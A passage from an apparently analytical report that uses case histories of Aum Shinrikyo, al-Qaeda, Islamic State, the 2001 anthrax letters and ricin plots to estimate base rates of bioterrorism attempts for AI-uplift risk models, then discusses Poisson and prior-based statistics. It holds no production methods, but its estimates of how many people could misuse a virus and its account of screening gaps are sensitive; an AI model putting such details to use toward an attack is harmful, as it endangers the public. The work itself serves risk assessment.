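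The team's findings on persistence are less reassuring. Aum kept going despite accidents, years without results and the loss of whole facilities, and the team regards early failures as a warning that a group may succeed if it persists. The team concluded in its second edition that Aum had made substantial amounts of sarin in a laboratory but never got its purpose-built factory to produce any. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor and a participant, told the team that a few more years would have been enough. His opinion is useful because he was there, but he was not a production specialist and nobody can test the claim.

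According to Bleek, Asahara decided that American officials talked up bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting time on it.

### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda's ambitions exceeded the scale of its weapons projects. Osama bin Laden said publicly in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer who led American intelligence work on the threat, writes in a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center that bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, personally ran an anthrax project in parallel with an effort to get a nuclear weapon. Mowatt-Larssen thinks the anthrax was probably intended to have an effect like that of a nuclear bomb if the leaders could not obtain one. He also thinks al-Qaeda probably expected to use such weapons inside the United States in the campaign that would follow the September 11 attacks.

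Very few people worked on al-Qaeda's chemical and biological weapons projects. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, reported in 2004 that Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biology degree from an American university, had spent several months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory he helped set up in Kandahar, Afghanistan. Other members carried out and filmed crude chemical tests on dogs. The only public budget figure comes from an al-Qaeda computer that Wall Street Journal reporters obtained in Kabul. Messages on it from 1999 set aside $2,000 to $4,000 to start this work. Later spending may have been higher, but nothing suggests that it approached Aum's.

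Mowatt-Larssen calls the anthrax project sophisticated, which seems too strong for a few months' work by one biology graduate. He may be right, since he had access to intelligence that outsiders have not seen, but nobody has published evidence that the project produced a usable weapon.

Al-Qaeda's nuclear contacts caused more alarm. In August 2001 bin Laden and al-Zawahiri met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, two scientists who had worked in Pakistan's nuclear programme. Pakistan detained both men that autumn. Bin Laden claimed to have a nuclear capability two months after the September attacks, but the Combating Terrorism Center's *Reevaluating Al-Qa`ida's Weapons of Mass Destruction Capabilities* found no evidence that the effort went beyond talk. Members seeking nuclear material had also fallen for scams. *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor*, a RAND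 study by Daly, Parachini and Rosenau, compared the two groups' nuclear efforts and concluded that even large resources and a friendly state's protection do not guarantee success. It also found that Russian nuclear materials and expertise were better protected than many Western analysts had claimed.

The American invasion of Afghanistan in late 2001 ended the Taliban's protection of al-Qaeda. By then, the group's central organisation had carried out no CBRN attack, so its weapons projects had caused no casualties. Brynjar Lia, a Norwegian terrorism researcher, told RFE/RL that without its Taliban hosts al-Qaeda lacked the capacity to develop a nuclear weapon and had turned to surviving and fighting a war of attrition with conventional attacks.

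Analysts still disagree about what al-Qaeda meant to do after 2001. Salama and Hansell (2005), in *Does Intent Equal Capability?*, noted that many press reports had described attempts to make or obtain CBRN agents, and asked whether the group's ability matched its ambition. A religious ruling issued by the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd in May 2003, which Stenersen examines, is often used as evidence of the ambition. Al-Fahd argued that Muslims could use weapons of mass destruction against the United States in return for Muslim deaths, which he put at nearly ten million. His ruling gave permission but does not show that anyone had a plan. Lia reads al-Zawahiri's writing on mass-casualty attacks more as an answer to Muslim critics of al-Qaeda than as a guide to its weapons plans. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* points out that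 there is almost no information about the leaders' internal discussions.

Harmouch (2026) argues that al-Qaeda's programme is still a cause for concern because it was institutionally more durable than people remember, recent statements and internal publications signal renewed intent among senior leaders, and groups now operate in a far more permissive environment. The documents may well show intent, but in the past al-Qaeda's intent was a poor guide to what it could do.

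### Islamic State

Islamic State had by far the most resources of the three because it governed territory. After taking the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, it seized the university's laboratories, equipment and chemical stores and put its own scientific experts to work there. UNITAD, the United Nations team that gathered evidence for prosecutions, summarised these findings in *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*. UNITAD's head told the Security Council that the staff were small teams of experts, some of them from abroad (Global Issues, *'Turning point' reached for survivors of ISIL crimes in Iraq*, 2021).

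Islamic State's programme was meant partly for military use and partly for killing civilians whom the group regarded as heretics. UNITAD found that the group's highest leaders authorised the use of chemical weapons and offered cash rewards to units that used them. The programme developed at least eight toxic substances and made weapons from two. Its staff tested poisons on prisoners, and members at least explored making anthrax. UNITAD gives no overall budget for the programme.

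On 8 March 2016 Islamic State fired at least 27 rockets containing sulfur mustard, a blistering agent, at Taza Khurmatu, a town of mostly Shia Turkmen south of Kirkuk. Two children died and thousands of residents sought treatment. UNITAD, the UN investigative team, found reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers had genocidal intent. It lists at least 12 other occasions in Iraq between 2014 and 2017 when the group may have used chlorine or mustard, and says the authorities may have stopped four attempts in Baghdad in the summer of 2016. By 2021 it had identified more than 3,000 victims.

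UNITAD's mandate did not cover Syria, but in February 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the treaty banning such weapons, attributed a mustard attack on the Syrian town of Marea in September 2015 to Islamic State. This was the first time the OPCW had directly blamed a non-state group for a chemical attack in Syria, according to IDSA's *OPCW Probe Implicates ISIL in 2015 Chemical Attack on Syria* (2024).

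Outside military force ended the programme, but slowly. In January 2015 an American air strike killed a chemical weapons engineer who, according to the US military, had worked for Saddam Hussein's programme and joined al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005. American special forces captured another senior figure in the programme in early 2016, but Islamic State carried out the Taza Khurmatu attack within weeks. Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July 2017 and the rest of the group's Iraqi territory by December.

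### One programme or dozens of attempts

To include these histories in N, a modeller must first decide what counts as one attempt. Aum's programme could be one attempt, because one leader gave the orders and the same dozen people carried them out. It could be two, because the leaders dismantled everything in 1990 and began again in 1992. Each release could also count as a separate attempt.

Even the number of releases is uncertain. Danzig and colleagues count six biological and eleven chemical targets before the subway attack. They may be counting people rather than places, because the trucks alone targeted six places in 1990. START's CBRN event database attributes 27 attacks to cults of every kind, so its figure for Aum is at most 27. The subway attack could also count as five releases, since members boarded five different trains.

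The counts vary more for Islamic State. UNITAD's figures show 13 attacks in Iraq, 12 of them only possible. IHS Conflict Monitor, a commercial intelligence service, counted at least 52 uses in Iraq and Syria by November 2016. START lists 51 attacks by all groups in those two countries since 1990, including those by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007.

| What counts as one attempt | Aum Shinrikyo | Al-Qaeda's central organisation | Islamic State | Total |
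|---|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation's whole programme | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Each kind of weapon pursued or explored | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Each attack | 18 to 27 | 0 | 13 to 52 | 31 to 79 |

Al-Qaeda, whose leaders had perhaps the most ambitious aims, is absent from the bottom row because it never attacked with a CBRN weapon. Islamic State accounts for most of that row, mainly through its use of battlefield weapons.

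As with the stages of a plot, the choice of row doesn't matter if N and P use the same one. Tokyo is the only attack described here that is known to have killed ten or more people, so there was one success in three programmes, or one in 31 to 79 attacks, and the expected number of successes is one either way. Mixing rows causes large errors. Three programmes at the per-attack rate of 1 in 79 give about 0.04 expected successes, while 79 attacks at the per-programme rate of one in three give about 26, nearly 700 times as many.

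Counting each release separately also overstates the evidence from the failures. Suppose a group like Aum had a 50% chance of success. Six independent failures in 1990 would then have a 1-in-64 chance of happening, which would be good evidence that the chance of success was much lower. But if the liquid in the trucks was harmless, as seems likely, all six releases failed for the same reason and count as one failure, which would happen half the time.

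The programme is therefore the better unit for biological weapons, because a programme's releases share material, staff and mistakes. An AI system that corrected one of those mistakes would make every later release more likely to succeed. The attack may be the better unit for an insurgency that already has a working weapon and decides each week whether to use it. Murray and colleagues separate the number of actors from the number of attempts per actor, which can work for both cases as long as the modeller doesn't treat one actor's attempts as independent.

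The number of attempts per million people also depends on how a modeller counts members of a group. START's database of perpetrators records individuals, not groups, so it includes 46 people from cults. A modeller could count Aum as one attempt, as a dozen for the inner circle, or as several dozen. Most of those people would not have tried on their own, so counting each as an independent attempter inflates the rate for individuals.

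A modeller could also count the years during which an organisation had a programme under way, which come to roughly a dozen for these three. This measure reflects how long programmes lasted, which a count of launches ignores, and it suits a group whose chances improve with time. If Harmouch is right about al-Qaeda, its revived effort would add years even if it did not count as a new attempt.

### What the programmes had in common

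The number of serious programmes is small whether one counts groups or efforts. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) could name only Aum as a group that had tried to acquire and use biological agents to kill on a large scale. A decade later, Bleek knew of two non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax, Aum's and the 2001 letters.

Each group also had a refuge. Aum gained legal recognition as a religion in 1989, which gave it tax advantages and legal protection against state interference. The Taliban sheltered al-Qaeda, and Islamic State governed Mosul itself. Such refuges are rare, so a group with CBRN ambitions but no refuge probably belongs in a different reference class.

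Danzig's team suggested, in a passage quoted by Fox News, that bomb makers need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Aum spent about four years on weapons before its first deadly sarin attack. Islamic State, which controlled a university and had at least one veteran of a state weapons programme, moved faster.

All three groups used simpler weapons than they had hoped for. Aum went from bacteria to sarin. Al-Qaeda considered nuclear weapons and anthrax, but used hijacked aircraft. Islamic State looked into anthrax, but fired chlorine and mustard. Difficulty is the obvious explanation, but it is unclear whether these groups would have stayed with biology if it had been easier.

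Outside intervention disrupted the programme in every case, even when the authorities didn't know what they were disrupting. CNAS calls the Japanese police pursuit of Aum remarkably lax, yet three arrests for land fraud closed its weapons facilities for more than a year. By most accounts, though, Asahara ordered the subway attack to head off police raids he expected. A success rate based on these cases therefore reflects the policing and military action these groups faced, and would be too low for a group that nobody was watching.

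### Failure or persistence

Analysts draw opposite conclusions from these histories. Rosenau emphasises that Aum had impressive resources and dedicated staff and still failed with biological weapons. Stratfor describes the programme as the most ambitious that any non-state group has attempted, but its results as limited. If a cult with tens of millions of dollars and years of freedom to operate could not make anyone ill with bacteria, a smaller group's chances ought to be very low. Islamic State's record supports this reading in one respect. The group had no need for secrecy and faced no police, yet its best-documented chemical attack killed two people, while its rifles and bombs killed thousands.

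Danzig compares the threat from such groups to Russian roulette, in which a group may fire many empty chambers before reaching the loaded one. His team thinks Aum's blunders made it look harmless until it killed people. Binder and Ackerman expect most incidents to remain crude, but in *CBRN Terrorism* (2023) they argue that the potential for a true mass-destruction attack will persist and may grow because of new technologies and the precedent set by Islamic State.

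The disagreement depends largely on whether Aum failed because biological weapons are hard or because Aum was incompetent. Bleek thinks both were true. He calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that if the cult had overcome the obstacle that stopped it, several others would probably have stopped it later. This matters for uplift because the effect of an adviser's help depends on how many steps it covers. In an invented example with four steps, each with a 20% chance of success, the whole chain succeeds 0.16% of the time. An adviser who doubled the chance of success at one step would raise that to only 0.32%, while one who doubled it at all four would raise it sixteenfold, to about 2.6%. Aum's record cannot show how hard the later steps are, because the cult probably never got past the first.

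The evidence on the number of attempts favours the persistence reading. Three organisations in different countries, with different beliefs, each decided to pursue these weapons within about 25 years, and two went on to kill people with them. The record on the success chance of a biological attack favours the sceptics, but only weakly, because nearly all of it comes from one well-documented programme, Aum Shinrikyo's. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) shows how far that case has shaped official thinking. Years after 2001, it still appeared in military training manuals and served as the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism.

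The count of three is also a minimum. Japanese investigators concentrated on evidence for the sarin trials, and the CNAS interviews with members about the biological work began 13 years after the subway attack. If Asahara had given up after the anthrax releases of 1993, the only traces might have been some untested police samples and a few complaints from neighbours about a smell.

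## Individuals and insiders: the 2001 anthrax letters and lone plotters

People who work alone leave much less evidence than organised programmes, which leave behind buildings, budgets and dozens of witnesses. Sometimes investigators can't say for certain who a lone plotter was. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax bacteria to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Olvera's essay *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, based on interviews with laboratory specialists, counts this as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s.

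### The anthrax letters

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes two mailings from Princeton, New Jersey. The first, postmarked 18 September 2001, went to NBC News and the New York Post. The second, three weeks later, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Investigators think at least one more letter went to a publisher in Florida, though they never found it. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five of them died: a photo editor at the Florida company, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, who probably caught it from mail that had touched one of the letters. About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution, and one of the contaminated postal centres stayed closed for more than three years.

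Doctors mistook some of the first skin infections for spider bites. Nobody suspected an attack until early October, when two employees of the Florida company happened to go to the same hospital with similar symptoms. A more common disease might have been taken for a natural outbreak, as the Rajneeshees' salmonella was at first.

The FBI and the Postal Inspection Service investigated 1,040 people, more than 400 of them in depth. In 2007 they concluded that the bacteria descended from a single flask kept by Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. The rest of the case was circumstantial. Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and he could not explain why. The vaccine research he had pursued for more than 20 years was close to failure, and the attacks revived it. He also had a history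 of driving long distances to mail packages under false names. He died of an overdose on 29 July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence.

### What the reviews could and could not establish

The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to examine its laboratory work. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) agreed that the bacteria belonged to the Ames strain and had not been genetically engineered. It concluded that the genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask as the source, but that the science alone could not establish where the bacteria came from. The FBI had relied on a set of matching mutations without rigorously exploring whether the same mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory's stock.

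The committee also could not say how skilled the sender was. It estimated that preparing the material would have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. The Department of Justice had claimed that the sender must have had significant technical skill, according to Federal News Network's *One year after FBI closes Ivins case, doubts still linger*.

Three years later, *Anthrax* (2014), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found more weaknesses. The FBI's four contractors had each developed their genetic tests differently, and the FBI had not measured the uncertainty in the results. One test had a false-negative rate of 43%, according to Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed*, so it could wrongly clear a laboratory whose sample carried the mutation. Frontline's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* (2014)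 described a sample from one of Ivins's colleagues that tested positive for every marker, while its duplicate tested negative for every one.

The Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches* argues that the investigation as a whole identified Ivins, and that science rarely solves a case alone. This is fair, because neither review examined the ordinary police evidence or took a position on his guilt. Paul Kemp, Ivins's lawyer, told Frontline that this evidence amounted to some unexplained overtime. He also said many scientists thought one person could not have done the work in time, unnoticed, in a laboratory open all day.

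A court-authorised panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, later reviewed Ivins's medical records and found that his history of mental illness should have kept him from working with anthrax, according to CBS News' *Panel*. The Washington Times (2011) reported that the panel gave his motives as revenge and a desire for personal and career validation. The panel's findings make the FBI's account more plausible but add no physical evidence. Ivins is the most likely culprit anyone has named, but a modeller should not record the case as settled.

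### What the letters mean for a modeller

If the Department of Justice is right, the attacker was Ivins, a trained insider whose motive required public alarm but not many deaths. The letters fit this motive, since the sender wrote to only a handful of addresses, announced the attack, and in the first batch advised the reader to take penicillin. The case would then add nothing to N in a count of attempts at mass killing, but it would add one in a count of deliberate misuse by insiders, with five deaths as its contribution to h. It would also be evidence that people with this much training are held back by unwillingness rather than inability. An AI system would have added almost nothing to Ivins's chance of success.

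The letters may not have been meant to cause mass death, but there is evidence that Bruce Ivins, the suspected sender, wanted to kill many people. According to Lawfare, the psychiatric panel concluded that only his involuntary commitment had prevented a mass shooting. The Department of Justice also reports that in the month he died he told a therapy group that he planned to kill co-workers. The sender of the letters was at least reckless, because the postal workers who died were not his targets and the second batch left out the first batch's advice to take penicillin.

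If the attribution is wrong, the implications depend on who sent the letters. No other natural outbreak of the Ames strain is on record, so the bacteria almost certainly came from a laboratory's stock at some point, and the sender was probably an insider of some kind or had help from one. The case would therefore stay in the same reference class, but the motive would be unknown and the letters would be the only evidence of intent. The skill required would also be less certain. If somebody with modest training prepared the material in a few days, far more people could do the same than the FBI's account implies, and a modeller should raise P for people without Ivins's experience.

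A model would change most if an organised group had sent the letters. Near the end of its work, the National Research Council committee received limited information about an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Tests there had found inconsistent traces of Ames DNA but no bacteria that would grow, and the committee asked for a fuller scientific review. The evidence is thin, and the letters' jihadist slogans are easy to fake. But Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and Islamic State are not known to have killed anyone with a biological weapon, so even a small chance that one of them sent the letters affects an estimate for terrorist groups based on zero successes.

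A modeller could handle the doubt about who sent the letters by splitting the case between categories. For example, with made-up odds, they might count 0.8 of an event under trained insiders with limited aims and 0.2 under unknown senders, then check whether changing the split changes the final estimate much.

### R.I.S.E.

By contrast, the two founders of R.I.S.E., teenage college students in Chicago, wanted to kill almost everyone but had little ability to do so. According to the writer Koerner, one of them envisioned restarting humanity afterwards with eight couples, each recruit choosing a mate.

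One founder used his access to laboratories as a student and hospital helper to grow disease-causing bacteria. By early 1972 the plan had shrunk from all of humanity to the Chicago area, and nobody had released anything. Recruits who had second thoughts informed the authorities, and the founders fled to Cuba, where they spent time in prison. Pera eventually returned to the United States and received a light punishment. The other founder died.

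R.I.S.E. counts fully towards an attempt rate based on intent, because its founders intended mass murder and had obtained an agent. Its chance of success was probably close to zero. Recruiting also exposed the plot, a risk that someone working entirely alone does not face.

### Ricin plots

Ricin, a toxin from castor beans, is the biological agent that people acting alone choose most often. Binder reports that it featured in 69% of the biological events in START's criminal database, or about 20 of roughly 29. Only nine of all the biological events got as far as an attempted or completed attack.

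Four cases show how such plots usually develop.

| Case | Training | Intended scale | How far it got | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British couple, 2016 | One was a pharmacist | Unclear for the ricin plan | They dropped ricin and turned to a bomb | Counter-terrorism police arrested them first |
| Cologne, 2018 | No known scientific training | A crowd, using a bomb with ricin | The plotter made a small amount | A foreign intelligence service noticed his purchases |
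| Southport, England, 2024 | None; he was 17 | Unknown | He made ricin but never used it | Police searched his home after he stabbed three girls to death |
| Gujarat, India, 2025 | The main suspect was a doctor | Crowded markets, according to police | Preparation had begun, according to police | A counter-terrorism operation led to three arrests |

The evidence for these cases varies in quality. A German court sentenced the Cologne plotter to ten years in prison in 2020, and the Southport attacker pleaded guilty in January 2025 to producing the poison as well as to the murders. For the November 2025 case in Gujarat, India, this report relies on what police alleged when they made the arrests. START's published counts end in June 2024, before the Southport and Gujarat cases came to light.

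None of the four plots injured anyone with ricin. The British couple switched weapons, and the Southport attacker used a knife although he had ricin at home. This fits the view of Olvera's interviewees that people who want to cause harm usually choose whatever seems most likely to work, which tends to be a bomb, a gun or a chemical. *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, a teaching text, similarly concludes from six past incidents that a crude, small attack is likely and a sophisticated one with mass deaths is unlikely.

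How these plots were discovered also biases the record. In three of the four, the plotters had alleged or proven contacts with jihadists, whom intelligence agencies already watch. Police established no such contacts for the Southport attacker, and his ricin was discovered only because he committed a different crime. Lone plotters who lose interest before doing anything else that would expose them are probably missing from every database, and researchers disagree about how many there are.

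### How much training perpetrators had

Binder concludes that the 541 people in START's database of perpetrators generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills or experience. This is true even of most ideological perpetrators who carried out an attack.

The education figures seem at first to contradict him. START has education data for only 148 people. Of these, 54 (more than a third) had some postgraduate education, 51 had some undergraduate education, and 43 had gone no further than high school. Medicine, including pharmacology, was the most common field.

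But court officials and reporters are more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of one, so the 393 people whose schooling is unknown probably had less education than the others. If none of them had postgraduate education, the share who did would fall to 10%. A degree is also a poor measure of the relevant skill. A pharmacist or family doctor has usually never grown a dangerous organism, and may know what a poison does to a patient without knowing how to make it.

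Lone actors with an ideology are rarer than most discussions suggest. Of the 184 individuals in the database who acted alone, 136 had a criminal motive and 21 had an unknown motive. Only 27 had a known ideology, twelve of them right-wing and eleven Islamist. These 27 are spread over more than 90 years, so they are a poor sample for estimating how skilled the next such person will be.

Binder's finding that only insiders have done sophisticated biological work probably depends on the anthrax letters, since few other cases would qualify, so doubts about who sent them also apply to the finding. If Ivins did not send them, the finding may still hold, because the strain came from laboratories, but the type of insider responsible would be unknown.

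### Insiders and screening

Insiders differ from terrorists in their motives as well as their access. Binder notes that disgruntled scientists, who have long worried officials studying CBRN terrorism, appear more often in criminal cases than in ideological ones. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, the psychiatrist Ronald Schouten calls insiders who turn against their employers "grievance collectors" and thinks they pose a greater threat than outsiders. However, most of the wrongdoing he has in mind is fraud, so the comparison provides little evidence about weapons.

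The number of insider attacks also depends on how well employers screen their staff. Ivins omitted his psychiatric history from medical forms. He named a psychiatrist he had seen before the Army hired him, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records, CBS News reported. If they had, he would have lost his access to anthrax, and the record might contain no insider attack.

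Culp (2013) describes two expert panels that later considered how closely to watch scientists who handle dangerous organisms. Both rejected the measures that apply to people who work with nuclear weapons, such as random drug tests and annual psychological assessments. Neither discussed the risk that an insider might cause mass casualties. A modeller who projects the past rate of insider attacks forward assumes that screening will stay about as strict as it has been.

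### Why a few skilled people matter so much to the rate

Skilled people contribute little to N, but their P is far higher, so they can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that unskilled people make two attempts a year, each with a 0.01% chance of success, and skilled people make one attempt every 50 years with a 5% chance. Skilled people make about 1% of the attempts but account for five-sixths of the expected successes. Using an average P for both groups would give the right total today but hide where the risk comes from. If an AI system made unskilled people ten times as likely to succeed without helping skilled people, the total would rise to about two and a half times its current level, not tenfold.

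A rate per skilled person requires a count of skilled people. The two experts Olvera consulted gave very different estimates of how many Americans could misuse the genetic sequence of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students and removed those without the techniques, the equipment or the ability to work out the method for themselves, which left 6,000 to 10,000. Including private industry would multiply that by 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people but made larger cuts. He assumed that one in ten knew how to do a particularly difficult step, one laboratory in ten had the right equipment, and one person in 100 could work unsupervised for long enough, which left 40 to 70 people.

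They disagreed mainly about how hard the difficult step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night. The two sides in the anthrax case also disagree on the second question. The Department of Justice thinks Ivins prepared the material alone at night without anyone noticing, and his lawyer thinks that was impossible. The two answers imply different numbers of people who could do something similar.

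Investigators in the anthrax case faced the same problem on a smaller scale. A microbiologist at another Army laboratory named about twelve researchers who, as far as he knew, might have had the skill and equipment. The Department of Justice acknowledges that his list was incomplete.

At Ivins's institute, at most 377 people had access to the secure laboratories where the flask was kept or used between October 1997, when Ivins created its contents, and the attacks four years later. That is at most about 1,500 person-years, so one attack gives a rate of at least 660 per million people per year. This is far too high as a general rate, because the calculation includes only the institute that an attack apparently came from and leaves out all the laboratories where nothing happened.

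If a modeller derives the rate per person from the historical record, the size of the skilled group has no effect on the estimate of today's attempt rate. Suppose skilled Americans carry out one attack every 40 years, roughly in line with Olvera's count. That is one attack per 2,000 person-years if the group has 50 people, or one per 800,000 if it has 20,000. Multiplying each rate by its group size gives the same 0.025 attacks a year.

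The assumed number of skilled people starts to matter when the group grows. If an AI system gave 10,000 more people the same ability, and they were as likely to attack as the original group, a modeller who had assumed 50 skilled people would predict five attacks a year. One who had assumed 20,000 would predict an attack every 27 years. The first prediction is hard to believe, and the weak point is the assumption that newcomers would be as likely to attack. Ivins's alleged motive came from his job, where a vaccine programme was in trouble and his work had been publicly criticised. A novice with a capable chatbot would have no such grievance.

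## How a few cases become a yearly rate

To turn a list of cases into a yearly rate, a modeller decides which events to count, over how many years and among which people, then divides the number of events by the number of years and estimates how far off the result could be. With only two or three cases, each of these choices can change the rate several-fold, and statistical methods for small counts account for only part of the uncertainty.

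Righetti's estimate for engineered epidemics is a useful example because he shows his working. He estimates how often someone with a science degree seriously tries to turn a virus into a weapon, where a serious attempt means at least one month of sustained effort. Known attempts are too rare to count, so he looks for people who might have made one if they had been able to.

He starts with START's CBRN Event Database, which has 48 cases of individuals pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. Excluding toxins leaves 13. He could find the education of only about half of these people, and at least half of those seem to have had a degree, so he keeps six or seven of the 13 cases. He also uses a separate set of case histories by Rose Hadshar, who looked for people with relevant education who would have pursued a pandemic agent if synthetic biology had made it feasible. She arrived at about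 2.5 cases between 1970 and 2024. Aum Shinrikyo was her one strong case, and her six weaker ones included R.I.S.E., al-Qaeda and Islamic State.

Righetti settles on two cases in 30 years, or 0.067 a year. He thinks undocumented attempts push the true figure up, the unusualness of wanting to engineer a virus pushes it down, and these effects roughly cancel out. The figure of two cases is therefore a judgement, although the calculations below treat it as a count.

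The yearly rate also depends on the period chosen. Hadshar's 2.5 cases over 55 years come to 0.045 a year, a third below Righetti's rate. Starting the count in 1990 instead of 1970 leaves out R.I.S.E. Modellers may also want to start at a notorious attack, because reporting improves afterwards, but that guarantees at least one event and inflates the rate.

### The Poisson model

The standard tool for rare events is the Poisson model, which assumes that events arrive independently of each other at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per year, the chance of exactly k events in t years is

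P(k) = (λt)^k × e^(−λt) ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). Suppose the true rate really is two events per 30 years. A 30-year record then has a 27% chance of containing exactly two. It has a 14% chance of containing none, and the same chance of containing four or more. Somebody who looked at a different 30 years in the same unchanging world could easily conclude that the danger was zero, or twice as high.

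To find which rates are reasonably consistent with two events, a statistician reverses this calculation. The lower limit is the rate at which two or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For two events in 30 years, the limits are about 0.008 and 0.24 a year, or one event every 124 years and one every four. This is a 95% interval, meaning that intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. The chance of at least one event in the next decade is 49% at the central rate, 8% at the lower limit and 91% at the upper limit.

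More data would narrow the interval only slowly. Twenty events in 300 years give the same rate, with an interval from 0.041 to 0.10, and nobody has 300 years of relevant data. The alternative is to loosen the definition so that more cases count.

| Cases counted over 30 years | Number | Per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals pursuing any biological agent | 48 | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.1 |
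| The same, without toxins | 13 | 0.43 | 0.23 to 0.74 |
| People who might have tried to cause an epidemic | 2 | 0.067 | 0.008 to 0.24 |

The interval narrows as the definition loosens, but the intervals in the top and bottom rows don't overlap. Each interval accounts for chance in how many events occurred but is valid only if the modeller counted the right events, so a narrow interval around 1.6 doesn't help someone who needs the rate in the bottom row.

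### Fifty years without an event

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. Dividing zero events by 50 years gives an implausible rate of zero, but the Poisson model can still give an upper limit. If the yearly rate is λ, the chance of no events in 50 years is e^(−50λ), which falls to 5% when λ is 0.06. Rates above 6% a year therefore look implausible. Dividing three by the number of years is a shortcut to this limit. The stricter 2.5% cutoff from the previous example would give a limit of 7.4%.

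The ceiling doesn't distinguish a rate of one event per century from one per millennium. The chance of 50 years without an event is 61% if the yearly rate is 1%, and 95% if it is 0.1%.

The ceiling also applies to successes (N × P), not to attempts. If people had made one attempt every two years and all 25 had failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 11%.

To get a single estimate instead of a ceiling, an analyst needs a *prior*, the estimate held before seeing the data. It can be expressed as an imaginary record. Someone who thinks the rate is about one per century, but isn't very sure, can write down one imaginary event in 100 years. Adding the real record of no events in 50 years gives one event in 150 years, or 0.7% a year. A firmer belief is expressed as a longer imaginary record. Mathematically, the prior is a gamma distribution.

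| Belief before the data | Imaginary record | Estimate after 50 quiet years | 95% sure the rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | None | 2.0% a year | 6.0% a year |
| One per decade, held loosely | 1 event in 10 years | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| One per century, held loosely | 1 event in 100 years | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| One per decade, held firmly | 10 events in 100 years | 6.7% | 10.5% |

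The four analysts' estimates differ tenfold, although all of them use the same 50 years of data. Two of them started with an estimate of one event per decade, or 10% a year. The data lowered this to 1.7% for the analyst who held it loosely, but only to 6.7% for the one who held it firmly. The second analyst would need a good reason to be so confident in the starting estimate, and few people have one for an event that has never happened.

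The prior also has to come from something other than the 50 years without an attack. An expert asked today how likely an attack is already knows that none has occurred, so using that estimate as the prior would count those years twice.

### Attacks come in surges

Terrorist attacks don't arrive at a constant rate. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) reports that the number of deadly attacks worldwide rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. If the rate had been a constant 1,000 a year, with only chance variation, nearly every yearly count would have been between 900 and 1,100. Even excluding those two countries, the yearly count reached 857 in 2002.

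Clauset and Woodard used Poisson-style assumptions, or something close to them, treating attacks as independent and their sizes as drawn from one unchanging distribution. In *Editorial*, which introduced the published debate, Paddock (2013) noted that discussants had questioned whether terrorist events are independent and identically distributed. Clauset and Woodard agree that it would be foolish to believe that they are within particular conflicts or over very long periods, but argue that many local conflicts, each with its own causes, average out at the global level.

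That defence is much weaker for CBRN attacks. A handful of organisations produced the large surges in START's record, so there are too few independent sources to average out. Breiger and colleagues warn that CBRN events are linked by time, place and personal connections, which breaks the independence assumption. They grouped 175 well-attested events from 1998 to 2011 by similarity. One group was mostly chemical cases in Russia and other post-Soviet countries from around 1998 to 2001. Another was mostly attempts to get radiological or nuclear material after 2001, many of them linked to al-Qaeda. A third contained only cases involving lone Americans with biological agents. A single CBRN rate averages over these groups, although they have little in common.

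The Poisson formula gives too narrow an interval when attacks are clustered. START recorded 28 biological attacks and attempted attacks in 34.5 years, which gives an interval of 0.54 to 1.2 a year if all were independent. If seven people or groups had instead made four each (an invented split), there would be only seven independent decisions, and the interval would be 0.33 to 1.7 a year.

Quiet periods are also less reassuring when attacks come in campaigns. If a group starts a campaign once every 25 years on average and carries out ten attacks in quick succession each time, its long-run average is 0.4 attacks a year. The chance of a decade with no attacks would be 2% if the attacks were independent, but it is 67% because they come in campaigns. Most observers looking back over a decade would see no attacks and think the rate was far below 0.4.

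Counting campaigns instead of attacks deals with much of the problem. Aum's programme, for example, counts as one campaign. But a campaign may be hard to define when the attacker is a loose movement.

### A few attacks cause most of the deaths

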